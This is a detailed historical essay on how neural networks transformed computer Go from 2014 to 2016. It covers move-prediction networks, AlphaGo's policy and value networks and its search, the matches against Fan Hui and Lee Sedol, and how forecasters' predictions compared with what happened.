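Hut missed by more than 80 years and Coulom by about eight, but their errors were similar in proportion, since each expected a wait at least five times as long as the real one. Coulom's error was smaller in years mostly because he spoke 17 years later, when the remaining wait was much shorter.

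Hsu and Bowling look best in the table partly because they gave upper limits. "Within 10 years" would also have been correct if a program had beaten the champion in 2009, whereas "maybe ten years" can be too long or too short. Hsu's limit was riskier because he set it when the best programs were still weaker than good club players. Bowling set his when the best programs were already close to the top amateurs, and even the slow trend line of March 2015 reached parity in October 2019, just within his five years.

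## Neural networks that predicted expert moves, 2014 to January 2016

In December 2014, seven months after *Wired* printed Coulom's forecast of "maybe ten years", two research groups separately published neural networks that played Go reasonably well without looking ahead. The networks had learned to predict which move an expert would play. Programmers had used such predictions for several years to narrow their tree searches. Their simpler methods matched the expert's move in at most 41% of positions, while the better of the new networks matched it in 55%.

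### From a board position to a move

A convolutional neural network works on grids of numbers. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) turned each position into seven 19-by-19 grids, or planes. Three marked the stones of the player to move, with separate planes for chains with one liberty, two liberties, and three or more. Three more did the same for the opponent, and the seventh marked any point where the ko rule forbade a move. They added an eighth plane for the area just outside the board, because the network would otherwise treat it as empty points.

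The network's first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the planes. At each point it multiplies the nearby numbers by the weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. Here is an invented filter with a constant of −1, applied to a plane that has a 1 for each of the player's own stones:

```
Stones        Weights        Output

. . . . .     0   0   0      0  0  0  0  0
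. B . B .     1  -1   1      0  0  1  0  0
. . . . .     0   0   0      0  0  0  0  0
```

The only 1 in the output is at the gap between the two stones, where a move would connect them. A real layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, and the next layer applies its own filters to all their outputs, so later layers can respond to larger and more complicated shapes. The last layer gives each point i a score z(i), which the network converts into a probability:

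p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j), where the sum runs over all points j

The network's weights start out random, and the training program adjusts them using positions from real games. The error for a position is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the expert's move. It is 2.3 if p was 10% and 0.7 if p was 50%. The program works out how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Researchers test the network on games kept out of the training. Accuracy is the share of positions in which the network's most probable move is the one the expert played.

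### Graphics processors and game archives

Researchers had tried neural networks on Go since at least 1994, but the networks were small. One of the better ones, Markus Enzenberger's NeuroGo, reached about 13 kyu on the full board. In 2008 Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained a two-layer network that predicted 34.6% of expert moves, as good as any method of the time. Its accuracy fell to 21.8% when it wasn't given the previous moves, and it was too weak to play a reasonable game.

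By 2014 large networks with many layers had transformed image recognition. These networks ran on graphics processors, chips that do thousands of multiplications at once. Go researchers could buy the same chips, and they had plenty of recorded games to train on. Clark and Storkey used two archives, one of 81,000 professional games and one of 86,000 games between strong players on KGS, each with about 16.5 million positions. They trained their eight-layer network in four days on a single graphics card.

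The second group worked mostly at Google. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Maddison, Huang and colleagues trained a twelve-layer network on 160,000 KGS games using 50 graphics processors. They encoded each position in 36 planes, which also recorded how recently each stone had been played, how many stones a move would capture and whether it would win a ladder.

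Even this was not very expensive. Aja Huang, one of the researchers, announced the paper to the Go programmers' mailing list, and in the thread that followed, Huang's *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Hugh Perkins estimated what it would cost to train the networks on rented machines. He arrived at $125 for Clark and Storkey's and $2,025 for Google's. (The factors he listed for the second figure actually multiply to about $1,340.)

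### Playing without search

Clark and Storkey's networks played games by choosing the most probable move each time. They beat GNU Go in 85 to 91% of games and Fuego, a Monte Carlo program, in 12 to 14%. Clark and Storkey put GNU Go at 6 to 8 kyu and Fuego at 2 to 3 kyu under these conditions, and so estimated their own networks at about 4 to 5 kyu.

Maddison and colleagues varied the size of their network and tested each version against GNU Go:

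| Layers | Filters per layer | Accuracy | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% |

Depth helps partly because information spreads only a point or two per layer. In the three-layer networks, the score of a point depends on stones up to five points away, apart from what the input planes record about whole chains. With twelve layers, the distance is fourteen points, enough to cover most of the board.

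However, accuracy is a poor guide to strength when networks have different inputs. Clark and Storkey's network had a lower accuracy on KGS games (44.4%) than the three-layer network with 128 filters, but it won far more games against GNU Go. Clark and Storkey had deliberately left previous moves out of its input. Experts often answer near the last move, so knowing where it was makes prediction easier, but a weak opponent's last move may not need an answer. On the mailing list, Stefan Kaitschick called the use of this information "a kind of self-delusion". Using it can't have done much harm, since Google's network did so and, by Huang's estimate, was about 300 Elo points stronger than Clark and Storkey's. But nobody had tested the same network with and without it.

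Maddison and colleagues also compared their network's accuracy with that of Huang, a 6 dan, who predicted 52% of the moves in a sample. His margin of error was 5.8 points, which implies a sample of only about 75 positions if it is a standard error. A network that predicts moves as well as a 6 dan can still play worse than one. In a game of 150 moves, a network that is right 55% of the time departs from the expert's choice on about 34 of its own 75 moves. Many of those moves will be just as good, but a single bad one can lose a large group.

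Another of their experiments, in which one set of input planes gave the rank of the player to imitate, supports the same conclusion. Imitating a 9 dan instead of a 1 dan raised the network's win rate against a fixed opponent from 49% to 68%. The eight-grade difference between the players it copied produced a gain of about 136 Elo points, little more than half a dan.

Without search, the network was about as strong as Pachi with 10,000 playouts a move, but it won only 11% of its games when Pachi had 100,000. The network sometimes played as if it had misjudged whether a large group was alive. In a hand-written program, someone could find the faulty rule and rewrite it, but the network's errors could be corrected only by more training or by a search to check its moves.

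### Darkforest

Facebook's researchers started later but soon had a stronger network. Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu had worked on their program, Darkforest, since May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) made two main changes, using three times as many filters per layer as Google had and training the network to predict the next three moves instead of one. Predicting further ahead hardly improved the network's accuracy on the next move, but it raised the share of games it won against Pachi by 10 to 15 percentage points.

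The table compares the three groups' networks. The accuracies are for KGS games, and the game results are for each group's strongest network.

| | Clark and Storkey | Maddison and colleagues | Tian and Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2014 | December 2014 | November 2015 |
| Layers | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Filters per layer | 32 to 64 | 128 | 384 |
| Accuracy | 44.4% | 55.2% | 57.1% |
| Won against GNU Go | 87–91% | 97% | 100% |
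| Won against Pachi, 10,000 playouts | – | 47% | 94% |
| Won against Pachi, 100,000 playouts | – | 11% | 73% |

Raising the win rate from 11% to 73% is a gain of about 530 Elo points, or more than two dan, although prediction accuracy rose by only two percentage points. Tian and Zhu report an even larger gain against Fuego, but that comparison is unfair to Google's network, which had faced a newer and stronger version of Fuego. Darkforest's larger size probably explains much of the improvement. When Tian and Zhu cut it to about as many weights as Google's network, it won 43% of its games against Pachi with 10,000 playouts, or 56% if Pachi could not think during its opponent's turn. Google's network had won 47%.

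(When Google announced AlphaGo in January 2016, Silver and Hassabis gave 57% as its network's accuracy and 44% as the previous record. The comparison leaves out the company's own 55% and Facebook's 57%.)

Darkforest also earned ranks by playing people. Its strongest version without search held a steady 3 dan on KGS, a rank that Zen had reached with tree search in August 2010. Tian and Zhu found that it judged the whole board well but sometimes failed to make two eyes or lost a capturing race. It occasionally lost a ladder, probably because strong players rarely play out a losing ladder, so the archives contain few examples.

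### Adding tree search

Playouts and networks have different weaknesses, so combining them was the obvious next step, but the network was much slower. Google's graphics card took 0.15 seconds to evaluate 128 positions, or about 850 a second, while the tree search ran 47,000 playouts a second. Maddison and colleagues therefore let the search continue while the network evaluated positions. When the network's probabilities for a position arrived, the program used them to favour the likelier moves from then on.

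With 100,000 playouts a move, the combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games, a lead of about 325 Elo points. Pachi with 100,000 playouts led the same network by about 360 points. If the two results are comparable, Google's first published combination was about as strong as Pachi, which was ranked 2 dan on KGS, and much weaker than Zen and Crazy Stone. However, the combined program used very simple playouts. Hiroshi Yamashita, the programmer who had extrapolated the trend in 2011, thought it would be a "contender for strongest program" if it used the better playouts of Huang's earlier program Erica.

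Hideki Kato of the Zen team disagreed, arguing that the strength of a Monte Carlo program depends mainly on whether its playouts get life and death right, and that better move predictions help only a little. Joona Kiiski made the same objection on a chess programmers' forum, in a thread also titled *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*. The objection was reasonable, because a network that suggests moves in the tree does not change the playouts. To get around this problem, Jonas Kahn suggested on the mailing list in January 2015 training a second network to estimate the probability of winning from a position. Kaitschick and Darren Cook doubted that this was the right use for a network, but AlphaGo later used its value network for this purpose.

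Facebook's results showed how far a program could get with move predictions alone. Tian and Zhu made the search wait for the network at every new position and consider only the network's top three to five moves. Using 5,000 playouts a move, their program won all 250 games against Pachi, which used 10,000. The version on KGS, darkfmcts3, used 75,000 playouts and 44 graphics processors and held a stable 5 dan rank. It also won one of two games against a Korean 6p professional who gave it a four-stone handicap. The search missed moves that would save a group if they were not among the network's top few, and the program played poorly when there were two kos at once.

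Brundage counts darkfmcts3's rank as a rise of two to three dan in a few months. Much of that rise came from adding tree search and many graphics processors to an existing network, which a team can do only once. The program only matched a rank that Zen had first reached in 2011, but it did so unusually quickly, about eight months after the project started.

On 10 January 2016 darkfmcts3 came third in a monthly tournament on KGS, behind Zen and DolBaram. Tian and Zhu say that it would have come first if a time-management fault had not made it lose a won game against Zen. Wedd's report, *Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2016), confirms that the position was won, but its results table doesn't quite support their claim. If darkfmcts3 had won that game and the other results had stayed the same, it would have tied with DolBaram on six wins and on the first tie-break, then lost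 on the second. At least three of the eight entrants were using neural networks, but Wedd lists no graphics processors for Zen or DolBaram.

Zen19X briefly reached the 7-dan range that month, reportedly with the help of neural networks. This is weak evidence of its strength, but it suggests that networks were starting to end the long stall outside Google too.

### What a forecaster could have inferred in December 2014

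The two papers gave good reasons to expect faster progress. Both groups found that larger networks predicted better, and neither found a size at which the gains stopped. Maddison and colleagues' network did almost as well on new positions as on its training data, which suggested that a larger network could learn more from the same games. Programmers widely considered Go knowledge the main bottleneck, and networks could learn it from archived games instead of programmers writing it by hand.

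The second paper was also evidence that a large company had taken an interest in computer Go. Three of its four authors worked at Google, and it stated that the overall aim was to build a strong Go program, as Martin Müller pointed out on the mailing list. When asked for game records, David Silver replied that he and his co-authors had approval to release only what was in the paper.

Playing strength was much less certain. The published programs were still several dan below the best, and nobody outside Google knew how much a network would add to a program like Zen. If a forecaster had assumed that networks would restore the 2008 to 2012 pace of 1.38 stones a year, the remaining 3½ stones would have taken until mid-2017. At the average pace since 2008, about 0.8 stones a year including the stall, they would have taken until mid-2019. Both dates are later than AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol,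 but five to seven years earlier than Coulom's forecast of 2024.

None of the main reactions that month gave a date for computers beating the best players. *MIT Technology Review*, quoted in American Go E-Journal's *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (2014), said it was "only a matter of time" before they did, but noted that Clark and Storkey had not claimed their method would do it. In *How Computers Might Conquer the Game of Go*, a post on his economics blog, Kling wrote that if the magazine was right, the world of Go was "about to be completely upended". The programmers on the mailing list discussed filters, training costs and the best way to combine networks with search. Yamashita called the results "incredible" but did not mention his 2011 forecast, which had a year left to run.

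Bowling gave his five-year limit in January 2015, a month after the papers came out, but Brundage did not publish it until March 2016. Members of the Life in 19x19 forum discussed both papers when they appeared, yet the median vote in the forum's poll the following summer was still for a date ten years away.

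## AlphaGo and the match with Fan Hui, October 2015

Google DeepMind worked on AlphaGo for about two years, mostly in secret, according to Müller. The only part of the project it published in that time was the December 2014 paper on move prediction. Like the programs that followed that paper, AlphaGo used a policy network to guide a Monte Carlo tree search and finished many of its simulations with playouts. Its main addition was the kind of evaluation function that programmers had given up on, a value network that estimates the chance of winning directly from the board position.

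### Learning from expert games

Silver and colleagues began with a policy network much like the earlier one. It had thirteen layers, and the version AlphaGo used in its matches had 192 filters in most layers. The data came from 160,000 KGS games between players of 6 to 9 dan, which contain 29.4 million positions. The team kept a million for testing and trained the network on the rest in all eight rotations and reflections. Training took three weeks on 50 graphics processors and covered 5.4 billion examples, or about 24 passes over the enlarged set.

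The paper's headline accuracy of 57.0% comes from a larger network than the one that played the matches. It had 256 filters and averaged its predictions over all eight orientations of each position. The match network scored 55.4%, practically the same as the 55.2% of December 2014. Without search, the larger network won 69% of its games against the match network. But it took almost twelve times as long to evaluate a position, and when AlphaGo searched with it, AlphaGo won only 5% of its games against the match version.

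The same tests help to settle an argument from December 2014 about whether a network should know the previous moves. Silver and colleagues trained networks of the same size on fewer input planes and played them against the match network:

| Planes | Information added | Accuracy | Games won without search | Games won with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | stones | 47.6% | 25% | 15% |
| 12 | how recently each stone was played | 54.7% | 30% | 34% |
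| 20 | liberties of each chain | 54.7% | 38% | 40% |
| 48 | captures, ladders and other effects of a move | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |

Information about recent moves raised accuracy by seven percentage points but added only about 44 Elo points to the network's own play. The liberty counts did not improve accuracy, but they added more strength than the recent moves did. Stefan Kaitschick was so far largely right that previous moves make a network look better than it is. In a tree search, though, information about recent moves added about 186 Elo points, perhaps because much of a search consists of exchanges in which each move answers the last.

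### Improving the network by self-play

A network trained to imitate experts learns to play likely moves, which are not always winning ones. Silver and colleagues therefore made a copy of the policy network and let it play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training program went back over the copy's moves. If the copy had won, it adjusted the weights to make those moves more probable, and if the copy had lost, to make them less probable. In symbols, the change to the weights ρ after a move a in position s is proportional to

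z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

where p(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to the move, and z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. With z fixed at +1 and an expert's move in place of the network's own, this is the rule for learning from expert games.

The method is crude, because a good move in a lost game gets the same penalty as the blunder that lost it. It works because good moves turn up more often in won games, so the errors cancel out over many games. The copy played 1.28 million games in one day on 50 graphics processors. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from learning tricks that worked only against the latest version.

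The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, a gain of at least one dan. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 playouts a move. Pachi was ranked 2 dan, so the improved network played at about 3 dan. Silver and colleagues compare the 85% with the 11% won by the network of December 2014. Tian and Zhu's network had meanwhile reached 73%, but they published that result in the same month that Silver and colleagues submitted their paper.

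AlphaGo guided its search with the original network, which worked better there than this stronger one. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a variety of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrates on a single best one. A search needs several candidates to compare. The self-play network instead produced training games for the value network.

### Why the value network needed 30 million games

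The value network has almost the same layers as the policy network, but it outputs a single number between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). An output of 0.3 means a 65% chance of winning. The training program gives the network a position from a game and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the output and the game's result.

Silver and colleagues first tried this with the KGS games. The error fell to 0.19 on the games used for training but stayed at 0.37 on new ones, so the network had memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. An average game in the archive supplies about 184 positions, which all have the same winner and differ from one to the next by about one stone, so a network can lower its error by recognising the game. The archive therefore held 29 million positions but only 160,000 independent results, far too few for a network of this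 size.

To get around this, they took only one position from each game. That required as many games as positions, and since no archive had tens of millions of expert games, the self-play network had to play them. They made each example as follows:

1. Pick a random number U between 1 and 450.
2. Let the original policy network play the first U − 1 moves for both sides.
3. Play one legal move completely at random.
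4. Let the self-play network finish the game for both sides.
5. Store the position after the random move together with the winner, and discard the rest of the game.

The random move and the less predictable play before it made the positions more varied. After a week of training on 30 million such positions, the network's error was 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on new positions, so it was almost as accurate on positions it had not seen.

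Strictly speaking, the value network predicts who would win if two copies of the self-play network played on from the position, and these were players of about 3 dan. Any mistake they make regularly can distort the estimate. Even so, one look by the value network predicted the winners of expert games better than 100 ordinary playouts, at every stage of the game. It was nearly as accurate as 100 playouts with the self-play network choosing every move, for a fifteen-thousandth of the computation. (At 150 moves a game, 100 playouts need 15,000 evaluations, while the value network needs one.)

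The three rounds of training took a total of 29 days on 50 graphics processors, equivalent to about four years on one. That total excludes the time spent playing the 30 million games and trying designs that did not work.

### A fast policy for playouts

The policy network took about 3 milliseconds to choose a move, which was much too slow for playouts. AlphaGo therefore used a separate playout policy that chose a move in 2 microseconds, 1,500 times faster. This policy looked for small patterns of stones and liberties around the previous move and around each candidate move, added up the weights of those it found, and turned the totals into probabilities. It had about 110,000 patterns and other features, with weights trained on 8 million positions from games on the Tygem server. It matched the expert's move in 24.2% of positions, less than half the policy network's rate.

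Silver and colleagues write that AlphaGo's playouts contained less hand-written knowledge than those of the best existing programs. To make up for some of this, AlphaGo stored the most probable moves from the search tree, along with the stones around them. If the same surroundings came up in a playout, it usually played the stored move.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

The search repeated the same four steps as earlier Monte Carlo programs, but AlphaGo selected moves and evaluated positions differently. At each position in the tree, it followed the move with the highest value of

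Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of the simulations through the move, on the scale from −1 to 1; P is the policy network's probability for the move; n is the number of simulations that have gone through the move; N is the number that have gone through all moves in the position; and c is a constant, which Silver and colleagues set at 5. The second term is a bonus. It is proportional to the policy network's probability, and it shrinks as the move gets more visits.

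Take an invented position with 153 legal moves after 400 simulations. The policy network gives 60% to move A, 20% to B, 5% to C and 0.1% to each of the other 150, which the search has not tried yet. Since √400 = 20, the bonus is 100 · P / (1 + n):

| Move | P | Visits (n) | Average result (Q) | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 299 | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| B | 0.20 | 79 | 0.08 | 0.250 | **0.330** |
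| C | 0.05 | 22 | −0.05 | 0.217 | 0.167 |
| each of the others | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The next simulation goes through B, which has slightly worse results than A but has had few visits relative to its probability. Under the UCT rule, the search would first have tried each of the 150 untried moves, which would have taken 150 simulations. With AlphaGo's rule, it tries each of them only once the move's bonus has grown large enough, which would take about 3,600 simulations if the leading totals stayed near 0.3.

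When the simulation reaches the edge of the stored tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position there in two ways and mixes the results:

V = (1 − λ) · v + λ · z

Here v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one playout from the position (+1 or −1), and λ is the weight of the playout. The match version used λ = 0.5. Suppose the value network gives 0.30 for the player choosing between A and B, and that player loses the playout. The position then scores 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.35. B's average falls from 0.08 to (79 × 0.08 − 0.35) / 80 = 0.075, and its total to 0.322, still the highest. After four simulations in a row with this result, B's total is 0.299 and A's is 0.301, so the search goes back to A.

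When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, which in this example is A. If that move does not also have the best average, AlphaGo searches longer before deciding. It keeps the part of the tree below the move it plays and continues searching while the opponent thinks.

Most of the engineering went into keeping the slow networks and the fast search busy at the same time. Ordinary processors ran the tree search and the playouts, while graphics processors evaluated positions as they came in. Until the policy network had processed a new position, a faster pattern-based policy supplied temporary move probabilities. To save work, AlphaGo stored a new position only after about 40 simulations had reached it. Forty search threads ran at once. Each recorded three imaginary losses along the line it was exploring, so that the other threads would search other lines until the real result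 arrived.

### Results against other programs

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo, running on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, against Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi, Fuego and GNU Go. Each program had five seconds a move, except Pachi and Fuego, which ran a fixed number of playouts. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games. Judging by the win rates in the paper, its one loss was to Zen.

A score like that shows that AlphaGo was much stronger, but the weaker side has to win some games before the size of the gap can be estimated. Silver and colleagues therefore also gave the opponents four handicap stones. They kept komi in force because they had trained the value network only for a komi of 7½, so the head start was worth three free moves. AlphaGo still won 77% of these games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. A 77% win rate corresponds to a lead of 210 Elo points, or a little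 under one stone. Added to the three free moves, this makes single-machine AlphaGo about four stones stronger than Crazy Stone. A version that ran on many machines won 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

Zen ran on 8 processors and Crazy Stone on 32, the most each program could use, but the versions on sale may have been weaker than the ones that had earned 6 dan on KGS. This difference could explain part of the gap, but hardly four stones.

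### AlphaGo with parts removed

In the paper's most informative tests, Silver and colleagues switched off parts of the program. All versions ran on the same machine with five seconds a move. Versions without the policy network used the faster pattern-based policy instead.

| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2,890 |
| yes | no | yes | 2,416 |
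| yes | yes | no | 2,177 |
| no | yes | yes | 2,077 |
| no | yes | no | 1,655 |
| yes (no search) | no | no | 1,517 |
| no | no | yes | 1,457 |

On the same scale, Crazy Stone was rated 1,929, Zen 1,888 and Pachi 1,298. With playouts alone, AlphaGo was an ordinary Monte Carlo program, slightly stronger than Pachi and much weaker than Crazy Stone and Zen.

Removing the policy network lowered the full program's Elo rating by 813 points, removing the playouts lowered it by 713, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. AlphaGo therefore lost the least strength without the value network, the part that programmers had considered hopeless. Silver and colleagues emphasise that the version without playouts still beat every program other than AlphaGo, and conclude that value networks are a workable alternative to playouts. They are right, but the version with playouts and no value network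 won 61% of its games against the version with a value network and no playouts.

The policy network contributed the most, raising the rating of the version with playouts alone by 959 points, or about four dan. This contradicts Hideki Kato's argument of December 2014 that better move predictions would help a Monte Carlo program only a little. The version with both a policy network and playouts had the same basic design as the program that Maddison and colleagues had described that month. Although everything in it came from human games, it was rated nearly 500 points above Crazy Stone. Self-play affected the match program only through the value network, so it accounted for at most about two dan of AlphaGo's lead over its rivals.

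These figures depend on how the tests were set up. Silver and colleagues had tuned the program with all its parts in place, and in versions without the value network, they gave its graphics processors to the policy network. Some pairs of versions also played few games. But the full program was clearly stronger than every reduced version, as it won at least 95% of its games against each. The two methods of evaluation probably make different mistakes. The value network gives a general judgement based on fairly good play, while a playout follows one line of weaker moves to the end of the game and counts the result exactly.

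### The hand-made parts

In the announcement, Silver and Hassabis said the most significant aspect of AlphaGo was that it used general machine learning rather than being an expert system built from hand-crafted rules. This fairly describes how AlphaGo judged moves and positions. Nobody had programmed in what a strong group looks like or how much a corner is worth. Unlike many earlier programs, it also had no opening book, and it didn't use RAVE, the shortcut that had helped MoGo, because RAVE no longer brought any benefit.

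Several parts of AlphaGo still depended on people's knowledge of Go. The networks' input planes gave the liberties of each chain, the number of stones that a move would capture or expose to capture, and whether a move would fill the player's own eye. Two planes gave the results of a small search that read out ladders, which had troubled Darkforest. The playout policy had features for saving a chain from capture and for more than 8,000 shapes in which a move inside a group's eye space can stop the group from making two eyes. The pattern-based policy that stood in for the policy network also had features for moves that expose one's own stones to capture and for the distance from the previous two moves. People had also designed the search, set its constants, and programmed it to use most of its time in the middle game and to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell below 10%.

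AlphaGo could have done without most of this. In the tests of input planes, it lost only about 70 Elo points when the planes for captures, ladders and eyes were removed from its policy network, and about 115, or half a dan, when the liberty counts were removed as well. The value network and the playouts kept their own features in these tests, so removing them everywhere would have weakened AlphaGo more. The human games were harder to replace, because the policy network's probabilities came from them and the self-play network started from that network's weights.

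### Five formal games and five fast ones

Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, had won the European championship in 2013, 2014 and 2015. He played AlphaGo at DeepMind's London office from 5 to 9 October 2015, behind closed doors with an independent referee. He had chosen the time limits and playing conditions. They played one formal game each day, with an hour per player followed by three overtime periods of 30 seconds, and one informal game with only the overtime periods. Both sides had agreed that only the formal games would decide the match. All ten were even games with a komi of 7½.

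AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0. Fan Hui lost the first by 2½ points after 272 moves and resigned the other four, two of them after fewer than 170 moves. AlphaGo won the informal games 3–2, with Fan Hui winning on the first and last days.

The distributed version of AlphaGo played the match, using 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs according to the paper. One machine kept the search tree and sent positions to the others for playouts and network evaluations. Some accounts give 48 GPUs for this match, but that figure probably comes from another version. The single-machine version had 48 CPUs, and the version that played Lee Sedol had 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, according to Google DeepMind (2017).

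Even with all this hardware, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. Feng-hsiung Hsu had expected that a champion-level Go machine would need to be much faster than Deep Blue.

The formal score is good evidence that AlphaGo was stronger than Fan Hui, since an equally strong player would win all five games only 3% of the time. There is much weaker evidence that AlphaGo played worse in fast games. If the time limit made no difference, both of its losses would still fall in the five fast, informal games 22% of the time. AlphaGo won eight of the ten games overall, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points, or one amateur dan. With so few games, the true lead could easily have been half or twice as large.

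That is a far smaller lead than the games against other programs would suggest. Wedd's rules rate a 2p such as Fan Hui at 6⅔ dan. If AlphaGo on one machine was four stones stronger than a 6-dan program, and the distributed version was another stone stronger, the distributed version should have been more than four stones stronger than Fan Hui. He would then have won about one game in 300. Either Crazy Stone and Zen played below 6 dan at five seconds a move, or beating similar programs by a wide margin does not mean beating people by an equal margin. Silver and colleagues' rating scale has the same problem, because these ten games are its only link between programs and humans. The scale puts Fan Hui 979 points above Crazy Stone, or more than four dan, although the handicap matches of 2012 to 2015 suggest a gap of one or two stones.

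### The target it met

AlphaGo met the easiest of the three targets for a Go program by beating a professional in an even game. No program had done this before on the full board. The match did not test whether AlphaGo could beat a top professional.

Both publications blur this difference. Silver and colleagues write that AlphaGo "plays at the level of the strongest human players", which they could not have known from ten games against a 2-dan professional, two of which it lost. Silver and Hassabis quote the ten-year forecast as being about "the world's elite group of Go professionals" and then call Fan Hui "an elite professional player", as if his defeat had already disproved the forecast. But they also named Lee Sedol as the next opponent, so a better test would soon follow.

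DeepMind kept the result secret for 110 days, from the last game until the announcement on 27 January 2016, the day before the paper appeared in *Nature*. Silver and colleagues had submitted it on 11 November, and the journal accepted it on 5 January. In the meantime, the public record showed no sign of a breakthrough. Zen and DolBaram both lost to human players that autumn, and adding those games to a trend line would have given a later forecast for the first win in an even game, which had already happened.

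## The match with Lee Sedol, March 2016, and what confirmed it

After Google's announcement, people had six weeks to predict how AlphaGo would do against Lee Sedol, a South Korean 9-dan professional with 18 international titles. Lee expected to win 5–0, or 4–1 on a bad day, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* reports that he had looked through the five published games against Fan Hui and concluded that the program played like a top amateur.

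Lee's forecast that he would win 5–0 or 4–1 was sound for the version of AlphaGo that had played Fan Hui. Brundage puts Lee at about 3,500 on the rating scale that gives Fan 2,908. AlphaGo's results against Fan put it about 240 points above him, at roughly 3,150. At those ratings, Lee would have won 88% of his games against it and had an 89% chance of winning the match 5–0 or 4–1. But he wrongly assumed that he would face the same version in March.

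Other forecasters were less sure than Lee Sedol that he would win. Jonathan Schaeffer thought he would, but compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy who lacked experience. Hajin Lee, a professional and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, gave the two sides equal chances. Go experts had found errors in AlphaGo's play against Fan, especially in its handling of the board as a whole, but nobody outside DeepMind knew how much the program had improved since then.

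### A projection from thinking time

Silver and colleagues had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware at two seconds a move, and its rating rose from about 2,200 to well over 3,000 as the hardware increased. Brundage extended that trend to the equivalent of five minutes a move and estimated a rating of about 3,500, Lee's level, assuming no improvement to the program itself.

Five minutes is 150 times as long as two seconds, or a little over seven doublings. To gain the 350 or so points it lacked, AlphaGo needed about 50 points per doubling, half of what MoGo had gained in 2008. Brundage acknowledged, however, that returns might fall at higher levels of skill. He also overestimated the time per move. Each player had two hours and then 60 seconds a move, an average of between one and two minutes a move in games of this length. Correcting for this removes one or two doublings, or 50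 to 100 points, though AlphaGo could regain some of that by searching during Lee's turns.

On this basis the match would have been close, with Lee slightly ahead. Brundage nevertheless gave AlphaGo "a very good chance", because he expected better algorithms as well. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said the team was improving every part of the program, and he seemed confident. Unlike anyone outside the company, he could also compare the current version with the one from October.

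(Thore Graepel, a member of the AlphaGo team, recalled on the tenth anniversary that "nobody was expecting it to be solved any time soon", as quoted in ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*. Yamashita and Bowling had both expected it within five years.)

### What had changed since October

DeepMind had hired Fan Hui to help the team prepare. The main technical change, which the company explained in its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, was to the value network's training games. In October these had come from a policy network playing without search. For the March version, the complete program played them with search, and the team repeated the process several times, so the value network learned to predict the winner between far stronger players. The team also made both networks larger and ran them on Google's own chips.

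### The five games

The match took place at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul from 9 to 15 March, with a prize of one million dollars. The games were played without a handicap, under Chinese rules. Aja Huang placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. All five games ended in resignation.

| Game | Date | Black | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | Lee | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 March | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 211 |
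| 3 | 12 March | Lee | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 March | AlphaGo | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 March | Lee | AlphaGo | 280 |

In the first game, Lee tested the program with an unusual seventh move, which commentators thought was a mistake, and AlphaGo answered it well. Lee recovered in the middle of the game but then made several errors. Cho Hanseung, another Korean professional, said AlphaGo had improved greatly since October.

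Move 37 of the second game is the best known of the match. Lee had a stone on the fourth line from the right edge, and AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, placing a stone diagonally above it on the fifth line. A shoulder hit limits the opponent's growth towards the centre but encourages them to take territory along the edge. That territory is small on lower lines, but players had long considered it too much to give away on the fifth, so the commentators at first took the move for an error. In return, AlphaGo got a stone facing the centre that proved useful later in the game.

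*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game at 1 in 10,000. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying, and said afterwards, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." The estimate presumably came from the policy network, which had learned to predict human moves. If the search still used the rule for selecting moves from October 2015, a move with such a low probability might have waited for some 360,000 simulations before getting its first. AlphaGo could therefore find the move only by searching extensively, and it kept returning to the move because the results were good.

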